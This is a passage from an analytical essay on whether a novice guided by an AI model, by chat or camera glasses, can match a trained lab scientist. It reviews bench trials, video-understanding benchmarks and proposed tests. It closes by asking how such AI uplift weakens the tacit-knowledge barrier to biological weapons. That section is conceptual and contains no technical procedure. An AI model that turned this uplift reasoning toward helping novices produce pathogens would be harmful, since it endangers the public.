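The bench trial gives a little evidence on whether letting the model see the bench would help. The models could take images, and about 60% of the AI group uploaded some. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't count images sent to Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the group's use of AI.

People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The odds ratio was 0.95, where 1 would mean no relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 1.52, so images could have helped a fair amount or made things worse. The trial also didn't assign image use at random. Participants had more reason to photograph cells that looked sick, so uploading images could have been associated with failure even if the images helped. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a commentary published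 by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that it will probably take more data to know whether images help.

The result does count against the simplest version of the claim, that a model only needs to see the bench. These models could see photographs, and using photographs more often made no visible difference. But a photograph shows only one moment, and the novice chooses which. A novice who has put a part in the wrong place because it seemed the only place for it is no more likely to photograph it than to mention it.

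Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This comparison may slightly understate how helpful AI was, since people who liked the models had several to choose from and may have split their votes. Even so, people with the best models of the day often preferred videos, which couldn't answer questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text can.

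If so, the novices lacked a view of an expert's hands, which a camera does not give them. The camera lets the model see the novice's hands, and the argument that the pair is an expert concerns only that. A model that watched every movement but could reply only in words would still have to describe a good stroke of the plunger, and many novices would rather be shown one. The obvious remedy is for the model to find or make a suitable demonstration when it notices a mistake, which neither YouTube nor the chat models in the trial did.

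Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to think the models had helped them less than they had believed in the second week, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups found the work about equally frustrating, so the AI users were probably reacting to the models rather than to the difficulty of the tasks.

### A camera in Los Alamos

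In a small study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tried a model that could take video but abandoned the idea before the main experiment. That experiment was a three-day task that involved getting harmless bacteria to make a protein. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model, which they questioned by typing.

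Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, and tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. Experts also gave some help to participants who were stuck, so the successes weren't entirely the work of a novice and a model. The results are consistent with a benefit from AI, as the researchers say, but almost equally consistent with no benefit.

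While designing the study, the researchers first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech as well as text, expecting untrained people to prefer it. The volunteers found it distracting. Some disliked its voice or its frequent questions, and some had trouble pointing the camera at their work. Most ended up relying on text.

The model also gave bad instructions for using the equipment. They called for pressing a red button on machines without one so often that the researchers named the fault the "red-button problem". A camera is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake by showing the model the actual machine. Here the model seems to have described a typical machine instead, much as GPT-4o gave the usual answer about Schrödinger's cat when the cat in the question was already dead.

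The volunteers could at least see that there was no button, though the instruction left them confused about what to do next.

These impressions come from a few people who informally tried an early product, and they shouldn't count for much against the models of late 2026. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect video and speech to be essential to a laboratory assistant for people with little skill. But their experience shows that attaching a camera to a model is not enough to give it a useful view of the bench.

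### A model on call

In both bench studies, therefore, the model received information only when a novice sent it a message. In the larger study, people with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. A novice could ruin a sample and carry on, and the model could not help unless the novice noticed something wrong and asked. The novices and models mostly lacked the continual adjustment that Pino requires of a competent group.

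This design made sense because the researchers wanted to know what people could do with the AI already available, and in mid-2025 that was mainly a chat window, which participants opened on a laptop or phone. Los Alamos had tried the alternative and found that people ignored it. Trials of this kind are also slow, so one designed around how people use AI in one year will usually report its results the next. METR says that the larger trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

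There appears to be no published bench trial of novices with 2026 models. The biology tests in the system cards that AI companies publish with new models mostly score written answers and plans. In the nearest recent work, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, tests models alone on 100 tasks. The models interpret raw results from routine laboratory work, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. These tasks are closer to bench work than exam questions are, and a model that can't read a blurred image in a test is unlikely to read one from a novice's phone. But the tasks begin after somebody has produced the results, and most of the novices found producing them hard.

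Forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the 2025 trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists, who know the work best, expected 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted only 7% for a repeat in 2026.

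That now looks too low. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task, and that they answer badly written questions better. If better advice doubled the success rate for that task, as the notebooks suggest it might, the share of people completing all three core tasks could rise to perhaps 10%, even with no change in their manual skill. That would be a substantial gain from typed questions alone, but most people would still not complete all three. Many of their remaining mistakes would be in how they handled the materials, and the model could help with those only if people thought to mention them.

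## What continuous video adds

With continuous video, novices no longer have to mention their mistakes, because the model can watch them work. The best-known system of this kind is LabOS, which Le Cong's group at Stanford and Mengdi Wang's at Princeton introduced in October 2025. The wearer puts on light glasses with a camera and a display that shows the protocol, the written instructions for the experiment, one step at a time. Cong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LabOS*, describe a loop between the model and the wearer's hands:

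1. The glasses stream video to a server, which receives it in segments of about 5 to 10 seconds.
2. A model looks at four frames from each second and compares them with the protocol.
3. The model works out which step the wearer is on and whether it looks right.
4. The glasses show or speak a short correction, or the next step.

Continuous video is much closer than a chat window to the continual adjustment that Pino requires of a competent group. But the adjustment comes several seconds at a time and depends on what the camera is facing.

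### Corrections that arrive late

The model can't analyse a segment until it ends. By then, whatever the novice did at the start is 5 to 10 seconds old, and sending the video, analysing it and returning an answer take more time. A plunger stroke lasts only a second or two. In the dye task, the novice might already be mixing the next tube when advice came through the glasses to let the plunger up more slowly. The advice could improve the next stroke, but the previous tube would still be wrong unless the model also prompted the novice to redo it.

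Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a display that warns wearers who reach for the wrong tube before they make the mistake. Reaching for a tube takes about a second, so the loop in the paper would usually be too slow to warn the wearer in time unless they hesitated.

A poor connection makes the delay worse. According to the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Methods and Notes*, the glasses store video during an interruption and send it afterwards. The system marks those frames as late and keeps them for its records. The frames may help someone find out later what went wrong, but the novice gets no warning at the time.

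Many mistakes do no harm if they are caught within ten seconds, though. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at Harvard called APEX, which uses mixed-reality goggles. In one of its examples, the wearer set a machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30. A wrong setting has no effect until somebody presses start, so even a slow warning can prevent the damage.

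### What the camera misses

The volunteers at Los Alamos had trouble pointing a camera at their work. Camera glasses solve that problem, but they still point wherever the wearer's head does. If a novice is watching the pipette tip and has forgotten about the dial, the model doesn't see the dial either.

APEX can track what a machine is doing only if the wearer keeps checking the machine, which can interrupt the work. Lin and colleagues count this among the system's limits. Even with a clear view, a single frame may not show whether someone is putting a silicon wafer into a machine or taking it out, so APEX determines this at a later stage, using the step the person has reached.

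Human experts have similar trouble when they watch through someone else's glasses. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) summarises a study that analysed 15 teams in simulated emergencies, where ambulance crews wore camera glasses so that remote physicians could advise them. Communication broke down less often than by radio, but the physician and the crew shared visual attention only 55.6% of the time on average, and missed views affected their coordination. The physicians understood what they saw, so a model that recognised everything in view would presumably have the same problem. A second camera fixed above the bench would help, and LabOS can use one.

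### How well the models of 2025 followed the work

Cong and colleagues first tested whether existing models could understand laboratory video. They built a benchmark called LabSuperVision from more than 200 videos that researchers recorded during real experiments, most of them 2 to 10 minutes long. Five experts marked where each step began and ended and labelled any mistakes, such as bad timing or a lapse in sterile technique. Half the videos contained no mistakes.

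Each model had to write out the procedure it had watched and, as a separate job, list the mistakes. Five human experts scored the answers from 0 to 5, and so did GPT-5, which was generally harsher. In the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best score for writing out the procedure, at 2.86. The supplement gives the same model an expert score of 2.40, without explaining the difference. The two documents also disagree about how many people recorded the videos, with 7 in one and 15 in the other. Either way, the scores are low. These are the experts' averages from the supplement, with one row added for comparison:

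| Model | Writing out the procedure | Finding mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Cosmos-Reason-1 | 2.20 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 7B | 1.93 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o | 1.83 | 2.03 |
| A system that never reports a mistake | n/a | 2.50 |

The last row follows from the scoring rules. A model that never reports a mistake gets 5 for a video that has none and 0 for a video that has some, so it averages 2.5. All four models scored lower than that, presumably because they often reported mistakes that weren't there. A model that never reports mistakes would be useless to a novice, though it wouldn't mislead anyone.

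General models also fell short in *From Sensing to Reasoning*, which tested models on tasks for automated laboratories. None exceeded 80% overall accuracy when it had to follow a protocol and safety rules, and the paper recommends keeping experts available as a fallback.

Cong and colleagues then trained their own models, starting from the openly available Qwen-VL and using tens of thousands of short laboratory clips. The largest detected errors with more than 90% accuracy and beat GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a big improvement, but the 90% can't be compared directly with the 2 out of 5, which measures something different. For the 90%, the model only had to decide whether each clip followed or violated the protocol, and guessing would get half of them right if the two groups were equal in size.

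Ten minutes of bench work makes 60 ten-second clips. Suppose three contain a mistake and the model judges both kinds of clip correctly 90% of the time. It would probably catch all three mistakes or miss one, but it would also raise about six false alarms, so about two out of three warnings would be wrong. Requiring several clips to agree would cut the false alarms, but it would also delay the warnings and miss any mistake that showed up in only one clip.

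Models can also improve without special training. APEX gives ordinary Gemini models the protocol, a list of the equipment and a running record of what the wearer has done. It recognised errors with 96% average accuracy, while models that had only the current frame and the list of steps did far worse. Some of a general model's apparent visual mistakes therefore seem to come from lacking information about what happened a minute ago. However, Lin and colleagues chose only four errors, all from one procedure, and ran five trials. The errors included wrong settings and stopping a machine too soon, which are easier to spot than a careless thumb movement.

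### Seventy deliberate mistakes

The most informative test of error detection comes from a laboratory that studies proteins. In *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann (2025) recorded a scientist deliberately making 70 mistakes during 28 experiments totalling 421 steps. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 compared each finished recording with the protocol. The agent took about two minutes to write up its notes on each recording, so the test measured what it could see rather than how fast it could react.

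The agent found 74% of the mistakes, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. It caught about 52 mistakes and raised about 75 false alarms, nearly three per experiment. Most of the false alarms came from fast actions, which could fall between frames because the agent looked at only one frame per second. LabOS takes four frames per second, which should help.

Skowronek and colleagues think it is better to flag a possible mistake for review than to miss a critical one. This makes sense if the reviewer is a scientist, who can glance at the tube and ignore a bad warning. A novice can't do this reliably. If the model wrongly tells a novice that they skipped a tube, they may add the dye to it a second time.

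The results also varied a lot by the type of mistake:

| Type of mistake | Example from the dye task | Share that Skowronek and colleagues' agent caught |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a step | Forgetting to mix a tube | 91% |
| Doing a step badly | Drawing up the wrong amount of liquid | 53% |
| Doing steps in the wrong order | Taking liquid from a tube before mixing it | 38% |

So the agent was very good at noticing omissions but mediocre at noticing steps done badly. Even the 53% may overstate its chance of noticing the novice's 5% shortfall, because the people who labelled the recordings could at least identify the scientist's mistakes.

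### The novices who performed like experts

The Scientific American headline is based on one ordinary research task. After a week of training with LabOS, junior scientists got cells to make more of a certain protein. Cong, who leads the project with Wang, told the magazine that their results were identical to those of experts: "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor." Neither the article nor the paper mentions a judge from outside the project, or one who didn't know whose results were whose.

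The paper itself claims less. It reports that junior scientists achieved "over 80% efficiency", measured by the amount of protein in the cells. It doesn't report how many of them took part, how many attempts they needed or how well similar people did without the glasses. The junior scientists may also have had a good deal of laboratory training already, so they weren't necessarily novices. In two other projects, on stem cells, two researchers wore the glasses. In one of these, the system recorded an experienced researcher, and Cong and colleagues plan to use the recording to coach a novice but don't report any results from doing so.

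This shows that people can do good work while wearing the glasses, but it gives very little evidence of how much the glasses helped. A week of training followed by good results is also what someone would expect if the model were a coach. Kourosh Darvish, a scientist at the University of Toronto who had no part in the project, told Scientific American that the work was promising but that shared standards and validation would be critical.

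The APEX experiments are better evidence because they had a comparison group. Lin and colleagues set three tasks in a cleanroom, a nearly dust-free room where people make microscopic devices. The tasks were etching a surface, spreading a thin film on a spinning wafer and printing a pattern with light. Experts, novices with APEX and novices with only the operating manuals all did the tasks.

The novices with manuals often failed to finish. Those with APEX finished all three tasks, and within a single session they were as productive at etching as a typical experienced user. Their first films were within the target thickness range. These results count against the view that the model is only a coach, since one session leaves little time to learn a craft.

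One explanation is that the tasks don't require much craft. In the etching task, the novice loads the wafer and enters the settings, and the machine does the etching. Somebody who has never baked can make a decent loaf with a bread machine, and people would give most of the credit to the machine. This explanation fits the film task less well, since novices with only the manual either failed to produce a continuous film or got the thickness badly wrong.

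The comparison also favored APEX because it draws on recordings of experts doing each step, sometimes including their hand and eye movements, while a manual can't demonstrate a step. Novices in the Active Site trial rated YouTube above any single model, so demonstrations may account for much of the benefit. A fairer comparison would have given the other novices the same demonstrations and prompts on a tablet, with no camera watching them. Lin and colleagues don't say how many people took part, but the groups were probably tiny, because the graphs use solid and dashed lines to distinguish individuals, which wouldn't work for many.

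### Recording the experts

The novice in the original argument relied on a model trained mostly on text, while APEX and LabOS also use video of experts doing the task. Skowronek and colleagues tested how much of the experts' knowledge a model can put into writing. Scientists filmed themselves at work and explained what they were doing, and an agent turned each video into a protocol. Across ten procedures, human raters gave the protocols an average of 4.1 out of 5.

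This resembles the way Collins thought future machines might learn, from talk and action together. It should work best for relational tacit knowledge, such as the layout of the TEA laser. A protocol made from a video might have preserved that layout before anyone knew why it mattered. But a protocol can't give a novice the steady hands of the person in the video. A pair that depends on such recordings also owes part of its success to the experts who made them, just as Hutchins's pilots owed part of theirs to the people who printed the speed cards.

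Skowronek and colleagues tested their system only in the laboratory where they developed it, and they acknowledge that they don't yet know how well it would work elsewhere.

### Model vision in late 2026

All these systems used models from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. The remaining weaknesses of newer models are easy to miss because they usually get simple questions right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with perception than with text.

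These figures probably overstate how often models misread an ordinary scene, since Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But the stricter standard is the right one for the bench, because someone making a dilution series needs the model to be right about every tube. Telling which tubes already have dye is a lot like telling which mugs have steam.

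Many of the mistakes don't seem to be random, so a second look may not catch them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark from the AI company Elorian and Scale AI, sorted the failures of 24 models on 522 image and video tasks. Perception caused 53% of them and abstract reasoning only 5%. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. This weakens the case for using a second model as an independent evaluator, even one from a different company.

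Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses pulling ploughs. When asked whether certain chains were bearing the plough's weight, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that the chains hung slack, but they were taut. A model that makes this mistake may also have trouble telling whether a pipette tip is on firmly.

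In a similar example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person's head faces forward but the eyes point to the left, and GPT-6 Astra and three other models judged that the person was looking at the viewer. One of the failure patterns it illustrates is called "prior substitution", which seems similar to the overshadowing in the dead-cat example. According to the paper, its examples don't establish how common such failures are or what causes them.

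None of these benchmarks tests laboratory work, and a 2026 model with LabOS's special training would probably do better than LabOS did. Still, the results suggest that the problems with laboratory video remain. Models that are now excellent at reasoning are still weak at perception, and the argument that a model and a novice form one expert depends on the model supplying both.

### From getting a result to getting it reliably

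The claim about results holds up fairly well. The APEX novices produced good films and patterns, and nothing suggests that they were just lucky.

The reliability claim is harder to support, because nobody seems to have tested novices under deliberately varied conditions. LabOS and APEX were mostly demonstrations in their makers' own laboratories, and Skowronek and colleagues varied the mistakes but used a trained scientist. Their results do suggest that video would make the pair more reliable when a novice forgets a step or enters the wrong setting, because the model has a good chance of pointing out the mistake in time. Beginners commonly ruin experiments in these ways. Continuous video probably adds much less when success depends on how well someone handles the materials, because the model often misses the fault and the correction comes after the movement is over.

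For some of those faults, data from the instruments may be more useful than a better camera. Skowronek and colleagues also connected their system to the laboratory's instruments and to a record of past quality checks, so it can compare an instrument's current performance with its history and with experts' past decisions. Lin and colleagues would like cleanroom machines to report their status too. In the dye task, a model that received the instrument's readings directly and always asked for a solution of known strength could catch the 5% shortfall without seeing the novice's thumb.

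## How to test where the competence lies

When a novice and a model make a good dilution series, the credit might belong to the model, the novice, the way they work together, or whoever prepared the bench. A single success rate can't separate these contributions. Experimenters can learn more by changing one thing at a time and measuring how the success rate changes.

Let S(m, h, c) be the chance of success with model *m*, human *h* and conditions *c*, where *m* = 0 means no model and *h* = 0 means no human. A demonstration with one model, one novice and one well-prepared bench estimates a single value of S. The claim that the pair is an expert concerns how S changes when the model, the human or the conditions change.

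### Four comparisons

1. **Removal.** Take the model away and compare S(m, h, c) with S(0, h, c). The difference is the uplift.
2. **Replacement.** Keep the model, bring in another novice, h′, and compare S(m, h′, c) with S(m, h, c).
3. **Disturbance.** Change the conditions from c to c′ without warning, and compare S(m, h, c′) with S(m, h, c).
4. **Withdrawal.** Let the novice practise with the model for some weeks and then take it away. If h⁺ is the novice after practice, compare S(0, h⁺, c) with S(0, h, c).

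The removal test measures what the model contributes now, and the withdrawal test measures what the novice has learned. The withdrawal test needs a comparison group that practises for just as long without the model, because people also learn from practice alone. In the Active Site study, for example, most novices without AI eventually made accurate dilutions.

The three positions make different predictions:

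| Test | The pair is an expert | The pair is not an expert | The model is a coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Large fall | Perhaps a large fall | Large fall at first, smaller after practice |
| Replacement | No change, or a dip while the new pair adjusts | Depends on the new novice's own ability | The new novice starts from the beginning |
| Disturbance | Small fall, as for a trained scientist | Large fall when the fault takes experience to notice or correct | Large fall at first, smaller as the novice improves |
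| Withdrawal | Most of the gain disappears | No firm prediction | Much of the gain remains |

Removal does the least to separate the positions, since everyone expects a novice to miss a useful model.

The arguments for treating the pair as one expert differ on what should happen when a new novice replaces the old one. The original argument treats the hands as interchangeable, so the new novice should do just as well. On Pino's account, members of a competent group continually adjust to one another, so a new pair might do worse until the two have practised together. If swapping novices made no difference, that would support the original argument, but it would also make it harder to say that the competence belonged to the pair rather than just to the model.

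Disturbance is the most important of the four for the expertise claim, and the easiest to get wrong. The change has to be a surprise, because a pair that expects trouble will check everything. Experimenters should therefore scatter the disturbed sessions at random among routine ones. Trained technicians should face the same disturbances, because otherwise a pair's low score might only mean that nobody could have caught the fault.

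Collins could say that a pair that passed all four tests still wouldn't be an expert, because neither member belongs to a community of chemists. The tests measure ability, so they can't refute this. But his distinction between a salute and a greeting suggests that disturbances that change what the work is for should cause the most trouble. If a pair coped with these as well as a trained chemist does, the remaining disagreement would mostly be about what "expert" means.

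### Two pairs with the same record

Suppose pairs A and B each make 20 dilution series in routine conditions, and 20 more after an experimenter has secretly arranged a problem. A series succeeds if every tube is within 5% of its target and the series suits its purpose. All figures in this example are invented.

| Conditions | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| The pipette transfers 5% less dye than its dial shows | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
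| Two tubes have swapped places | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The camera fails for a minute | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A colleague mentions that the samples are weaker than the weakest tube | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All disturbed series | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The pairs are indistinguishable in routine work, and another 2,000 routine series might not reveal a difference. When the work is disturbed, a gap as large as 4 against 16 would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand if the pairs were equally good.

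With the faulty pipette, pair A carries out its plan and accepts the resulting series, which is smooth but inaccurate. Pair B measures a tube against a solution of known strength, finds it too weak and tries another pipette. When the colleague mentions the weak samples, pair A makes six accurate tubes that are useless for the comparison, while pair B realises that the series has to go further.

Only pair B looks like an expert, because people go to an expert partly for help with unforeseen problems. Pair A's 90% success rate depends on someone else keeping the bench in order.

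The gap between the two pairs depends on how often things go wrong. If *d* is the share of series with a problem, pair A's overall success rate is 0.9 − 0.7*d* and pair B's is 0.9 − 0.1*d*. In a well-run laboratory with problems in 5% of series, the rates would be 86.5% and 89.5%, a difference few people would notice. With problems in half of them, the rates would be 55% and 85%. A demonstration in the laboratory that built the system is therefore a poor way to tell the two pairs apart.

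The disturbance test suggests that pair B is competent, but it doesn't show where the competence lies. If the novice later works without the model and succeeds with 15 of 20 disturbed series, the model has taught the novice well, and the novice is becoming a technician. If the novice alone manages only 1 of 20, but a stranger who takes over with the same model gets 16 straight away, nearly all the competence comes from the model, and almost any adult could supply the hands.

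The best evidence for a joint competence would be a mixed result in which the novice fails alone, a stranger working with the model succeeds perhaps 8 times out of 20 at first, and this new pair reaches the original pair's 16 after some weeks together. Even then, the stranger might just have learned to pipette, so the experimenters would need to withdraw the model again to check. They should also give the original novice a copy of the model with no record of their sessions. If the success rate fell and then recovered, the pair's shared history would have contributed to their earlier success.

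### What a conversation can test

In Collins's imitation game, judges try to tell a real member of a group from a pretender by their answers. The pretender passes if the judges do no better than guessing. The game takes much less work than weeks of testing at the bench.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins describes a more elaborate version from 2015, which he took to find out how much his fluency had faded. He and eight other people answered eight questions on subjects such as detector noise and overlapping signals, and markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32. When gravitational-wave physicists did the marking, Collins got 25, close to the specialists' average of 27, although he could not do their work. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and social scientists who knew his work averaged 17.

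Other groups show the same gap between talking and doing. Collins and Evans's first games exploring this kind of expertise involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, people well socialised in a group's language can't be told apart from full members in conversation, while people without that socialisation can. A colour-blind person may talk about red and green as well as anyone, but shouldn't be the one to sort unlabelled tubes of red and green dye.

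Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis holds that a person who has learned a field's language but not its practice can in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that involves language alone. They call it a bold conjecture and say it may be wrong. If it is right, no imitation game can separate someone who can do the work from someone who can only talk about it, however good the questions are.

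The game can also fail people who are good at the work, such as a technician who makes perfect dilutions without knowing any theory. And it leaves out much of what scientists do. When the Physics World reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about the rule against mathematical questions, the physicist replied that mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer also considers getting equipment to work a central activity of science, and no written answer can test that. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes a similar distinction between memorising a driver's manual and being able to drive.

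If a model passed as a chemist in conversation, that would be good evidence that it was fluent in chemistry but very little evidence about S(m, h, c), because nobody in the test has to make anything.

Two social scientists with no special knowledge of the field marked the same answers in the 2015 game, and everyone sounded about equally expert to them. They gave the specialists 19, Collins 20, the other physicists 17 and the other social scientists 19. A novice who listens to a model is in much the same position, so the novice's confidence in the model is poor evidence that the model is right.

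In a bench version of the game, judges would set tasks instead of asking questions. They could ask a trained technician and the pair to prepare dilution series, disturb some sessions, and try to tell from the tubes and notebooks who had done which. Le Cong's remark about being unable to tell LabOS users' results from experts' describes something like one round of this game, though apparently not a blind one.

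### What the trials have tested so far

A trial that compares people with and without AI is a removal test, and most of the evidence on novices at the bench comes from such trials. In the largest one, removing the models made a small and uncertain difference.

Even that trial was a less exact removal test than the formula suggests. The people without AI still had the internet, so the trial measured what the models added to internet access. It also didn't test a single model *m*. Hong and colleagues report that participants could switch between models from three companies, and that new models became available during the trial, including Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

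People also varied in how much they used the models, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Heavier users weren't clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to a model, which may differ a lot from the effect of working closely with one.

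Righetti's METR commentary says that trials like this one measure a model's maximum capability combined with people's ability to use it. That is the right measure of what the pair can do, but a low score doesn't show whether the model or the novice fell short. To find out, someone has to read the transcripts and notebooks, as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they traced many of the DNA failures to bad advice.

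The other three tests have hardly been run. The trial offers some indirect evidence on replacement, because many different novices used the same set of models. Some succeeded and others didn't, which suggests that novices aren't interchangeable, although luck and effort must explain part of the difference. Hong and colleagues also checked whether earlier experience with biology or AI affected how much the models helped people grow cells. They found no clear sign that it did, but the groups were too small to rule it out.

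In the closest experiment to a disturbance test, a trained scientist deliberately made 70 mistakes on camera. The experiment tested whether an agent could find the mistakes in the finished recording, but no pair had to recover from them.

In part of the desk study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, to cancel out differences between people. This doesn't work as a test of withdrawal, because the study had no comparison that would isolate what they had learned from the models. If they did learn something, it would have raised their scores on the tasks without AI and made the uplift look smaller than it was.

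A withdrawal test would have been easy to add to the Active Site trial. On the last day, everyone could have repeated the dye dilutions without a laptop or phone. About four-fifths of each group had passed that task, so the test would have avoided the very low success rates that spoiled the main comparison. With about 75 people in each group, it would probably have detected a difference of about 20 percentage points. It would also have been cheap, since METR says most of the costs of such a trial are fixed.

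### Better than either alone

A much larger body of research asks whether people and AI do better together than apart. Besides comparing the combination with the human alone, it often uses a stricter baseline, the better of the two working alone. A combination that beats this baseline has "synergy":

synergy = S(m, h, c) − max[S(m, 0, c), S(0, h, c)]

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results and found that humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the human and to fall short of it when that was the AI.

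That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, but the latest update, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), finds the same pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents search for studies and extract the figures, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without. But only 171 of the results included a measure of the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

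The average may understate what people could achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people had a single session with no practice and never found out whether their answers were right. Where the AI explained its answers and people got feedback, synergy was 0.3, though the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

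This suggests that the dye task suits a novice, because an instrument can show after each series how far off it was. It also shows why a single session is a poor test of whether the model is a coach.

The average loss of 0.35 doesn't apply directly to the bench, because a model with no hands can't make a dilution and S(m, 0, c) is therefore zero. The novice is then always the better of the two alone, and the formula for synergy reduces to S(m, h, c) − S(0, h, c), which is the removal test again. This baseline is demanding at a desk but trivially easy to beat at the bench, where any model that helps at all has synergy by this measure, and so does a helpful printed protocol.

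It still works for steps that involve no manual work, such as calculating volumes or interpreting readings. The research suggests that a novice might do best to leave these decisions to a stronger model, and Zhang and colleagues' results on desk-based tasks are mostly consistent with this.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, more synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This offers only limited encouragement for the pair, even though they divide their work as sharply as possible. A good division of labour gives each partner the work they do best, but the novice does the pipetting only because the model can't.

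A trained technician, *t*, makes a better baseline for manual steps. If the pair's success under disturbance, S(m, h, c′), matches that of the technician alone, S(0, t, c′), the pair is working at a technician's level. If the technician does much better with the model than the novice does, the novice's lack of skill is holding the pair back. Experimenters could also replace the novice with a robot arm. If the model did as well with the arm, the novice would have been supplying little more than movement, and it would be hard to call the novice half of an expert.

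## What the answer changes in judging biological weapons risk

A standard argument for doubting that small groups could build biological weapons is that the work takes experienced people, who are hard to find. That argument is weaker if a novice and an AI model together count as an experienced person.

### The tacit-knowledge barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that biological weapons programmes were slow and expensive, and rarely produced what their governments hoped for, however much those governments spent. When the Soviet programme moved a process from one plant to another, experienced people had to move too, because documents alone weren't enough.

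Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difficulty to organisation. People pass on skills by working together for years and talking freely, but a secret programme keeps its staff apart so that nobody knows too much.

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), criticises American intelligence analysts for assuming that biotechnology spreads as easily as its equipment and publications do. Many commentators took one of her cases, a 2002 virology experiment, as proof that published information was now enough. Vogel found that the experiment depended on skills that had developed in one laboratory and that scientists elsewhere struggled to reproduce, much as Collins had found with the TEA laser.

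The argument that tacit knowledge slows the spread of these weapons goes roughly like this:

1. Making a biological weapon takes skills that nobody has fully put into words.
2. People acquire those skills mainly by working alongside others who have them.
3. The people who do the work must have the skills themselves.
4. So a group with materials and documents but no experienced members will probably fail, or take many years.

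AI guidance could undermine any of the three premises. Brent and McKelvey dispute the first by arguing that models can put into words what makes a technical project succeed. If the model is a coach, the second is in doubt, because a learner could get from a model what an apprentice gets from a mentor.

The idea that the pair is an expert challenges the third premise. On this view, nobody in the group needs the skill if a model watches the bench and somebody follows its instructions. Few people would have thought to defend this premise before, because only a person could have the skill.

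Even if the third premise is false, part of the barrier remains. The programmes Ouagrham-Gormley studied had skilled people but struggled to coordinate them, and a model that guides one person at one bench doesn't solve that problem. The model might make coordination easier, though, because a group that takes its advice from a model has less need to recruit outsiders.

The barrier also varies by task. In the Active Site trial, growing cells was much easier to learn without a mentor than the other core tasks.

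### Whether it matters what we call the pair

A weapon made by people who didn't understand it could kill as many people as one made by specialists. Someone trying to prevent an attack might therefore ignore whether the model and the novice form one expert and ask only what they can accomplish together.

A model and novice who failed together 99 times out of 100 could still be dangerous if enough people tried, because one success might be enough. If *N* people each independently have a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 1% chance each, 100 people would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

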